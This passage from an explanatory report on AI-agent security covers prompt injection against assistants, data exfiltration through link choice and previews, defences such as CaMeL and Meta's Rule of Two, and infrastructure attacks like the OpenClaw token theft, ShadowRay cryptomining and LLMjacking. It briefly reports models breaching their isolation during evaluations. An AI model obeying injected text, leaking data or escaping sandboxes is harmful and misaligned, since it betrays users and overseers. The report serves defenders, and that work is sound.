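This is a strong result, although it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each attempt in the second test had a 0.11% chance of success, independently of the others, all 2,638 attempts would still fail about one time in twenty. At that rate, an attacker who emailed 10,000 such agents would hijack about 11. Human testers found some weaknesses, mostly when the user had given the dot very broad permission or the attack used several apps. OpenAI tightened the rules on when a dot must ask its user and released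 the product while still working on known vulnerabilities.

### Can training solve the problem?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Nine months later, it reported that indirect attacks on its best model succeeded 0.21% of the time. The two statements are compatible, because the reported rate measures how often one family of attacks works now, not whether any attack will ever work.

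The gains are also smaller against attacks from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, the chances per attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%. That is a three- to fourfold improvement, compared with eighteenfold on OpenAI's own test. The two tests differ in other ways, but a model is likely to do best against the kind of attacker it trained with. Gray Swan's attacks also predate Astra, so nobody had adapted them to it.

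Training has made hijacking much rarer in tests, and an attacker who once needed a few attempts may now need hundreds. That will deter many criminals, but it is less reassuring when an agent reads thousands of strangers' messages and can transfer money, because one successful attack may be enough to cause serious harm. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers also need to limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from influencing its decisions.

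## Can a system be built so that a hijacked model does little harm?

Training makes an office manager's AI assistant less likely to follow an attacker's instructions in an email. Designers can also assume that an attack will eventually succeed, and build the software so that the attacker gains little. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares this to how companies manage customer-service staff who can issue refunds. Companies expect some callers to trick staff, so the software limits how much each worker can refund.

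OpenAI makes the comparison because the most effective attacks now resemble confidence tricks more than commands. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring and listed ordinary tasks, but it also said that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process, the attack worked 50% of the time.

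That figure applies to one email and one request, so it doesn't measure ChatGPT's general vulnerability. OpenAI says catching such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

### Sources, sinks and link checks

OpenAI limits the damage with source-sink analysis, an older method from software security. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attack needs a path from a source to a sink, so designers look for these paths and put a check on each. The manager's assistant has two obvious sources, her inbox and the web. Its sinks are sending mail, opening web addresses and saving notes.

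One of OpenAI's checks, Safe Url, covers the addresses that ChatGPT opens. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations builds an index of public web addresses.
2. When ChatGPT tries to open an address, the software looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, it loads automatically. If not, the software tells ChatGPT to find another way or warns the user.

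The reasoning is that an already public address is unlikely to contain a secret from the user's conversation. A list of trusted sites would protect less well, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. The check also stops some harmless links, such as OpenAI's example of a car-search link that includes the user's city. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, so every link to those sites needs the user's approval.

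An attacker can still send information through the choice of address, as Tenable and Radware did by using one page for each character. If an attacker has *N* pages in the index, each page the agent opens can reveal up to

log₂ *N* bits

A hijacked agent can leak a six-digit login code, which contains about 20 bits, through its choice of which of an attacker's pages to open. With ten pages, one per digit, it would have to open six, but with 1,024 pages it would have to open only two. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would hinder an attacker with a few pages more than one with thousands. After Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, Anthropic adopted a stricter rule that lets the chat app open only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned.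 As a result, Claude can't follow a link from one page to the next.

Designers also have to find every sink, and Willison describes several that they missed in 2026. The email app Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain, but Google Forms on that domain would save any data included in a web address. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved domains, but these included Anthropic's file service, so an attacker could make it upload the user's files to the attacker's account there. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval, and images in those emails leaked data when the user opened the messages.

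Data can sometimes leak through software outside the agent. The security company PromptArmor points out that chat apps such as Telegram and Slack fetch a preview of any link in a message. If a hijacked agent puts data in a link, the preview request sends that data to the linked site as soon as the answer appears.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that developers can apply before they write any code. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

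- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but it also covers actions such as deleting files.

Meta gives three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, which removes A. It could work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. It could write only to trusted recipients, or send a draft only after a person has checked it, which removes C.

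Two of these options have clear gaps. Mail from a friend is dangerous if an attacker has hijacked the friend's assistant, and a worm like Morris II would arrive from people the victim knows. Trusted recipients can also be victims. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the assistant emails a coworker asking them to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. No data leaves the company, but the email may still do serious harm.

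The rule also applies to one session at a time, but an attack can move between sessions. SpAIware did this through ChatGPT's memory, and the attack on Cline did it through a shared cache, a store of reusable files. According to Willison, the agent that sorted Cline's bug reports had no access to the publishing credentials, but it could fill the cache with malicious files. The nightly release process, which had the credentials, then loaded those files.

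Meta acknowledges several limits. The rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers, and it can fail if a user blindly confirms an action. It also fits poorly with agents that run in the background, because nobody is available to supervise them. An agent may still be unsafe even if it follows the rule, though breaking the rule exposes it to the worst attacks.

### Separating the reader from the actor

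The Rule of Two treats an agent as a single unit, but a designer can instead divide it so that the part that reads untrusted text cannot act. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such patterns, all following the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
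| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though a hostile request can affect the choice |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
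| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees the text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Distort what the reading model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Distort the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

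### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with a record of where every value came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains the design and tests it on newer models. Suppose the manager asks her assistant to send Julie the delivery date from a supplier's latest email.

1. A planning model reads the manager's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the supplier's latest email, extracts the date and sends it to Julie.
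2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email where the planning model can't see it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a reading model, which has no tools. The reading model returns a date, and the interpreter stores that too.
4. The interpreter records the origin of each value and who may see it. The date is therefore marked as coming from the supplier's email.
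5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The policy might forbid sending anything derived from private mail to a person without permission to read it.

If the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward a password reset, the reading model may follow it, but it can only return text. The program has no step that looks for the reset, and the email can't add one. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity. It holds even if the reading model follows every injected instruction, as long as the interpreter works and the manager's request is genuine.

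Hostile text can still influence which of the planned steps runs. If the program confirms an order when the supplier accepts the price and cancels it otherwise, a false email can decide the outcome. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering". They take the term from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which extends the approach to agents that operate a computer.

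### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences against an attacker that adapted to them. A model rewrote each injection over six rounds, given only the success rates of earlier versions. The agents handled tasks in banking, travel and workplace chat.

| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with CaMeL |
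|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 26% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77% | 53% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 28% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89% | 39% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 40% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL gave the best protection overall. Adapting the attacks hardly changed their success rate against CaMeL, but raised it from 0 to 28% against PIGuard, a filter, on GPT-4o-mini. The few attacks that got past CaMeL were all in the travel tasks, where agents rely on material such as hotel reviews. But CaMeL stopped the agents from completing between a third and three-fifths of the tasks they could otherwise do.

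CaMeL reduces performance less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 tasks in which several agents work together to manage industrial equipment. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers first had to add a description of what each tool returns, because the planning model must write code to handle results it never receives.

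Most of the remaining failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan too early. A CaMeL agent can only follow its program, so it can't take another step when it finds something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can. In some cases an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the program continued as if the dates were correct.

### Labels that follow the data

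CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, which security researchers developed decades before language models. Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, which determines who may see it, and an integrity label, which indicates how far to trust it. When a program combines two pieces, the result takes the stricter confidentiality label and the lower integrity label. A summary that combines a private contract with a stranger's email would therefore be confidential and untrusted.

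*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes several systems that apply this idea to agents. Fides enforces both kinds of label while an agent runs. Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have influenced a tool's sensitive inputs. NeuroTaint is designed to trace influence through both the model and the ordinary software around it.

Labels can miss cases where untrusted data influences a value without being copied into it. Suppose a program sets "approved" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is missing, the value stays "no" and the interpreter may still label it trusted, even though it depended on the email. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind and that Fides's confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover them. They propose a formal programming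 language with stronger guarantees.

A 2026 system called ROPE gives up some protection to keep the agent more useful. It accepts a sensitive input, such as the recipient of a payment, only if the value traces back to the user. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini completed 60% of its tasks with ROPE, more than twice as many as with CaMeL, and 4.4% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. On harder, more open-ended tasks, ROPE cut the attack success rate from 59.1% without a defence to 2.9%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 47% to 43%. The results are promising, but several of the researchers who ran the tests also designed ROPE.

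### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents delegate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents running on GPT-5.2, each with its own CaMeL protection. A coordinator could ask a database agent for information and ask a notification agent to send messages. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to Julie on Slack, but someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outsider.

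The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, in its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

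They also prove that in any such system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted text, some request will let that text shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can freely include earlier results in their instructions to each other.

With the multi-CaMeL defence, each agent sends its instructions and data through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model receives only the instructions. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. In a test with 949 attacks per model, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and none with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average.

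The attacks in this test did not adapt to the defence, and the guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent or from the user. It doesn't cover agents that exchange messages as equals in a group chat, which is how AgentWorm spread.

### Do people notice what they approve?

Many of these designs, including Zha and Wang's, can leave difficult cases to a person, but this works badly if the person has to approve too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

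In a controlled study, a research company had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code, and once in each session it replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But many ordinary users also avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

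In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default on most Claude Code plans. In this "auto mode", a separate model checks each action and blocks any that seem dangerous. It caught 937 of the 1,053 commands from the study, or 89%. Adding the human reviewers would hardly have helped, because they refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product works. An automated reviewer can also be fooled like any other model, as Rehberger showed later that month. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he prefers a sandbox, whose limits don't depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

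People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous, but the users were at least reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think reviewing an email is a fairly small burden on a computer but would be much harder through a voice assistant. They also warn that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in non-printing characters.

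### The email assistant, redesigned

The office manager's assistant has all three properties in the Rule of Two all day. A safer version could keep its four tools but use them differently:

- **Reading.** A planning model sees only the manager's request. A reading model without tools handles each email separately, so a stranger's message never shares a context window with a password reset.
- **Sending.** The software takes the recipient's address from the manager's request or from the conversation she is answering, never from the text of an email. She sees every draft as plain text, without hidden characters, and sends it herself.
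- **Browsing.** The assistant opens only addresses that she has typed or saved, and it cannot add anything to them. Its answers contain no images or links from outside.
- **Remembering.** The software saves a note only when she asks, and only in her own words.

This design would have a different effect on each kind of attack:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| An email asks for the latest password reset | Fails, because the plan contains no search for it and the reading model has no tools |
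| A web page plants a memory that leaks every conversation | Fails, because outside text cannot reach the memory |
| An email orders the assistant to copy it into every reply | Mostly fails, because each draft uses one conversation, though a copy could still spread within that conversation |
| A sender asks for confidential information | Can succeed if the manager lets the assistant search her other mail for the answer and then approves the draft |
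| An email contains a false delivery date or false bank details | Can succeed, because the assistant may repeat them in a summary or reply |

The last of these attacks is the hardest to prevent. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to tell a customer when a delivery will arrive. A hijacked reading model could return the wrong date, or add a sentence asking the customer to pay into a new account. The action and recipient would still match her request, so checking them wouldn't reveal the attack. The software could require the reading model to return only a date, which would block the extra sentence but not a false date. The manager might not notice the false date, because she used the assistant to avoid reading the supplier's email herself.

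She would also lose some useful services. The assistant could no longer answer routine enquiries overnight, learn her preferences by itself or follow a tracking link in a delivery notice. It also couldn't obey a request such as "do whatever the accountant's email asks", because the planning model can't write the steps without seeing the email. The assistant could show her the accountant's requests and let her choose which to carry out, but that would take more of her time.

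### Is a safe agent still useful?

Critics can argue that such designs remove the main reason for having an agent, which is to let it decide what to do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that most could not support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. Ma and colleagues observe that people often leave details to their agents. Users may turn off a protection that gets in the way too often.

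The best models may also gain less from such protection. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL could only make it less useful there. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this is weak evidence of how it would handle stronger attacks that adapt to their target, and the Gray Swan competition found successful attacks on every model it tested. CaMeL's advantage is that an attacker can't add a new step to its plan by trying thousands of different wordings.

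Better planning models should continue to reduce the loss of usefulness, but they can't remove it entirely, because no model can anticipate an instruction in an email that it isn't allowed to read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend building agents for particular jobs instead of trying to secure one that can do everything. They expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness, because its steps should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. That is true of summaries and ordinary replies, but not of requests like the one about the accountant.

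A company can also vary the restrictions to suit what is at stake. OpenAI, for example, offers ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode as an option for people at higher risk. The office manager could use the strict assistant for her mail and a separate, less restricted one for research on the public web. The second assistant would have no access to her mailbox, so if a web page hijacked it, the attacker could spoil her research but not read her email.

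## How are the servers and networks behind AI attacked, and what protects them?

The safer version of the office manager's assistant relies on ordinary software to store her passwords, check each recipient and keep outside text away from the planning model. That software runs on a computer connected to a network. An attacker who breaks into the computer can change the rules or copy the passwords without deceiving the model.

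Most recorded flaws in OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, did not involve the text the model reads. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorted 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Only 11 concerned the context window, which holds that text, while 28 concerned the distribution of plugins and skills and 431 concerned other parts of the software. The count probably understates prompt injection, because vendors don't always treat it as a security flaw, as OpenAI's first response to Rehberger showed.

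### The OpenClaw control interface

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, connects the agent to its owner's messaging apps, tools and files. The owner manages the gateway through a web page called the control interface, which sends a secret token to authorize its commands. Anyone with the token can send the same commands.

In February 2026, depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* described how an attacker could steal this token and take over the computer after the owner visited a single web page. The attack exploited two mistakes. The control interface accepted a gateway address from a link and connected to it immediately, so a malicious link could send the token to an attacker's server. The real gateway also accepted connections from any website open in the owner's browser.

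Most owners ran OpenClaw on their own computers and did not make it reachable from the internet. This didn't protect them, because the malicious page could reach the gateway through the owner's browser. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) confirms that installations accepting only local connections were vulnerable.

The token also controlled OpenClaw's safety settings. An attacker who had it could turn off approval requests and make commands run directly on the computer instead of in a container. The sandbox that stopped AgentWorm in every test would not have stopped this attacker, even though the sandbox had no flaw. One remedy, based on Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, is to require a second credential to change these settings.

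OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29 by requiring the owner's confirmation before the interface connects to a new gateway. Updating doesn't cancel a stolen token, so depthfirst advised owners who suspected a leak to replace their tokens. On 3 February, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded a working demonstration but no real attacks, according to the entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

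### How many gateways were reachable?

Some owners put their gateway on the public internet, where an attacker can contact it directly. *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of these gateways visible to Censys grew from about 1,000 to 21,639 in the last week of January 2026. SecurityScorecard, another company that scans the internet, soon counted 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that SecurityScorecard's count had passed 135,000 by 12 February.

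Estimates of the number of OpenClaw instances in late March differ by a factor of eight. *ASTELD* cites reports of more than 500,000, while CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) found 63,070 in Censys data from 31 March. Scanners recognise OpenClaw in different ways, and CyberDesserts notes that the results of two methods can differ a thousandfold on the same day. The project's own figure for April, just over 40,000 active installations, is lower than either estimate. These figures can't all measure the same thing, so they are better evidence that exposure was common than of the number of instances exposed.

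Most of the reachable gateways that Censys found in January still required a token for access. SecurityScorecard nevertheless judged 63% of the deployments it observed to be vulnerable. According to reports cited in *ASTELD*, attackers could take over more than 15,000 deployments directly through known flaws, or about 3% of the largest total.

CyberDesserts attributes the fall from 135,000 to 63,070 to owners who closed off access after the warnings, though part of it may come from comparing counts by two different companies. Closing the port, the numbered channel through which the gateway accepts connections, hides the gateway from the scans but leaves the agent with all its permissions. It also would not have stopped the attack through the browser.

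OpenClaw sensibly accepts only local connections by default, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. According to *ASTELD*, gateways end up on the internet because people misconfigure Docker (a program for running containers), install OpenClaw on a cloud server, or deliberately open it. Services on a private network therefore need authentication too, in case someone opens the network by mistake.

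### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. Its founder said an AI had written all of the code. Four days after the site opened, researchers at the security company Wiz looked through the code that it sends to every visitor's browser and found a key to its database.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that Moltbook's database service, Supabase, expects websites to publish this kind of key and relies on separate rules to determine which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so the public key worked like an administrator's password.

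Anyone who found Moltbook's mistake could read 1.5 million tokens for controlling agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and the private messages from 4,060 conversations. Some agents had sent each other keys for OpenAI's service in these messages, so the mistake also exposed OpenAI accounts, although OpenAI had nothing to do with it.

Visitors could also change the data, as Wiz demonstrated by editing a live post. Thousands of agents read Moltbook, so an attacker could have reached many of them at once by putting a prompt injection into popular posts. Wiz considers this a greater danger than the leak, although it did not test how many agents would have obeyed.

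Moltbook closed the holes within about three hours of Wiz's first message, but needed four rounds of fixes. The first two protected the tables Wiz had reported but left visitors able to edit posts. After the third, Wiz found more unprotected tables, including one with over 29,000 email addresses. Fail-safe defaults would have protected the tables nobody had thought about. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, so it was not hard to discover.

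### Model servers without a login

People who run open-weight models themselves often use a server program such as Ollama, which accepts prompts from other software and returns the model's output. If the server is reachable from the internet without a login, a stranger can see which models it has and use them at the owner's expense. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends accepting only connections from the same computer. Owners who need remote access can protect the server by adding a login or connecting through a virtual private network (VPN).

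That study found only one exposed Ollama server, but it searched routers and similar equipment, where few people would run a model, so it gives no estimate for the whole internet. The evidence is much better for Ray, an open-source framework that divides AI work among a cluster of computers.

Ray lets anyone who can reach its job interface submit a program, which the cluster then runs. The interface had no login because the developers intended Ray for private networks. Ray's documentation states that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." Security databases list this behaviour as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's developers dispute that it is a flaw. As of November 2025, no available version of Ray removed it.

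Criminals have exploited this design since at least late 2023. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) describes a new campaign by a different group. The attackers sent small jobs to many addresses to see which servers ran them. Once inside a cluster, they used Ray's own scheduler to start cryptocurrency-mining software on every machine. They also looked for cloud passwords and opened connections for controlling the machines by hand, one of which stayed open for 22 hours.

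To avoid notice, the attackers limited their software to about 60% of a cluster's processors, gave it the names of ordinary system processes and hid its use of the graphics chips from Ray's monitoring page. The software also shut down rival groups' miners. The attackers particularly wanted clusters with Nvidia A100 chips, which cost $3 to $4 an hour each to rent. Renting eight for a day would cost about $580 to $770.

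Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers, and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo Security, which sells protection for such systems, but the campaign is well documented because the attackers' commands and error messages were visible in the job histories of the clusters they had taken over.

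Patching worked for OpenClaw because its developers agreed there was something to fix. A company using Ray had to add the missing protection itself by keeping the job interface on a private network and checking from outside that strangers could not reach it.

### How criminals resell access to models

Attackers can use a commercial model with a stolen API key and don't need a server of their own. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the AI company knows which customer to charge. It usually works for anyone who has a copy.

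Agents tend to collect these keys. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* found that OpenClaw, then called MoltBot, stored keys and passwords as readable text in a folder on the owner's computer. Some remained in backup files after the owner deleted them. Ordinary data-stealing malware could therefore take them all without attacking OpenClaw. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) reports that the control interfaces also store keys for several AI services.

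In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach commercial AI models, apparently to sell the access, a practice it called LLMjacking. The seller runs a proxy server, which attaches a stolen key to each buyer's prompt and forwards it to the AI company. The buyer never sees the key, and when one key stops working, the seller can switch to another. Sysdig estimated that the customer whose credentials were stolen could face charges of more than $46,000 a day.

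Buyers may also want stolen access for things that would get their own accounts closed. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen keys to sell access to its AI services, along with ways around the safeguards. According to Microsoft, some buyers made sexual images of celebrities. Banning the account cuts off the customer whose key was stolen, and the buyer can switch to another stolen key.

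**Short-lived credentials** limit the damage from a theft. At $46,000 a day, a thief can spend about $1,900 with a credential that expires after an hour, but $92,000 over a weekend with a key that never expires. This protection fails if malware stays on the computer, because it can steal each new credential as it arrives.

**Spending limits** cap the financial loss even if a stolen key stays valid. A limit of $100 a day would be enough for many small companies but too little to be of much use to a reseller. However, a thief who reaches the limit also stops the company's own assistant from working until someone raises the limit or replaces the key. Spending limits also don't protect data, because reading one confidential file costs almost nothing.

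**A separate identity for each agent** means that each agent has its own key, rather than sharing one or using its owner's. If the office manager's research assistant leaks its key, she can cancel that key and leave her email assistant running. She can also see in the logs which agent made each request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in four other countries, recommends keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any agent or key that isn't on it.

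The same guidance gives a hypothetical example of an attack that a separate identity can't prevent. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and directs the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record every action under the agent's real name, so nothing looks wrong. The register would keep out an impostor but not this agent, which is genuine, so only narrower permissions would have limited the damage.

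### Shared graphics chips

Graphics chips are expensive, so cloud companies often run several customers' work on one machine. They commonly separate customers by giving each one a container, which has its own files and processes but shares the machine's operating system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. An attacker who escapes a container and gains control of the host machine may be able to reach the other customers' data.

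In July 2025 Wiz disclosed an escape of this kind, CVE-2025-23266, which it named NVIDIAScape. The flaw was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to Nvidia's chips. To set up a container, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with administrator rights. The helper accepted a setting from the customer's container, which a malicious customer could use to make the helper load their own code and run it on the host with the same rights.

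The helper was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. On a shared machine, an attacker could have stolen or altered other customers' data and models. Nvidia released a fix, and Wiz advised cloud companies not to rely on a container as the only barrier between customers.

A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container because it has its own kernel. An attacker who escapes from a container inside it still has to break through the software that separates virtual machines, which offers less to attack than a full operating system. Virtual machines lose some performance and take more work to set up with graphics chips. The software that separates them can also have flaws, so the most sensitive work may justify a separate physical machine. Isolation between customers does not protect a customer who leaves a Ray cluster open to the internet, because an attacker can connect to it directly.

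### Four barriers around an agent

A company that runs agents can also put barriers around each one. Suppose the office manager's company installs her assistant on an office server. Without restrictions, a hijacked assistant could read every file on the server, contact any website, copy the stored passwords and attack other computers in the building. Four barriers limit these powers.

**File isolation** puts the agent in a container or virtual machine with only the folders it needs, so it can't read unrelated files such as payroll records. It can still damage or leak the files it has, though making a folder read-only prevents the damage. The OpenClaw flaw shows that neither the agent nor anyone who steals its token should be able to change the isolation settings. The joint guidance recommends that agents never be able to change their own privileges.

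**An outbound allow-list** lets the agent contact only approved sites, and a firewall or proxy outside the sandbox enforces it. In the 2025 campaign against Ray clusters, cryptocurrency miners sent their results over the same encrypted channel as normal web traffic, so a rule that allowed all web traffic would have let them through. An allow-list would have blocked them, because no company needs its AI cluster to contact a mining service.

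The list might not have kept the malware out, because the attackers hosted it on code-sharing sites that a software company can hardly block. Infected machines fetched new versions from GitLab every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025, and within days they were using GitHub instead. When GitHub took down their files on 17 November, they put up a new copy the same day.

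An agent allowed to contact GitHub to download code may also be able to upload a stolen file to an attacker's account there, much as Claude Cowork could upload files through Anthropic's own file service. The firewall allows the upload in both cases because the site is approved. A stricter proxy can decrypt the traffic and allow only downloads, or only the company's own account. Even then, data can leak through the addresses the agent requests or through domain name lookups, as in the SalesBleed attack.

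**Credentials held outside the sandbox** can't be copied by a hijacked agent. The agent sends its request without a password, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the right one and forwards the request. The agent's container then has no passwords to steal, unlike OpenClaw's folder of readable keys. But the agent can still use the password through the proxy while it is hijacked, so the proxy needs rules that limit what the agent can do, such as letting it read the calendar but not delete it.

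**Network segmentation** divides a network into parts and allows only specified traffic between them. A worm like the one on the 33-machine test network would stay in one part unless it found a permitted connection it could exploit. Segmentation doesn't protect a program from others on the same machine, and CyberDesserts found that thousands of the computers running OpenClaw also ran databases. It also fails if a program connects two parts, as the browser did in the OpenClaw attack.

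Companies can also get these barriers wrong. OpenAI (2026) and others report that models reached outside systems during several evaluations in 2026 because their isolation was misconfigured or breached.

CyberDesserts describes NemoClaw, an NVIDIA product announced in March 2026 that adds a sandbox, enforced policies and outbound limits to OpenClaw. Packaging these barriers together should make them easier to adopt, because a small company is unlikely to build them all itself.

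None of the four barriers would have stopped the theft of the manager's password reset. Her assistant has to read her inbox, her mail server has to be on the allow-list, and the proxy would add her password to the request because sending mail is the assistant's job. The barriers keep a hijacked assistant from doing things outside its job, but the company has to rely on the assistant's design to prevent misuse of the powers it needs.

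### What official guidance asks for

Two official documents cover most of these measures, and neither binds an ordinary company by itself. The joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, comes from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and deals specifically with AI agents. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a European standard from December 2025, applies to AI systems in general.

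The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company must meet the requirements if it wants to claim conformity or if a customer writes the standard into a contract. The catalogue entry in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), from Estonia's standards body EVS, does not link the standard to any European directive or regulation.

| Measure | Joint guidance | ETSI standard |
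|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Recommends the minimum for each task, with credentials that expire when the task ends | Requires permissions on other systems only as needed, with a risk assessment |
| Agent identity | Recommends a separate identity and keys for each agent | No specific provision |
| Isolation | Recommends segmentation and separate domains for high-risk agents | Requires separate environments for developing and tuning models |
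| Limits on use | Recommends rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks | Requires controls on interfaces offered to outsiders, such as rate limits |
| Logs | Recommends continuous monitoring, and logs the agent can't edit | Requires logging, but only recommends analysing the logs |
| Incident plans | Recommends developing and testing them | Requires creating, testing and maintaining them |

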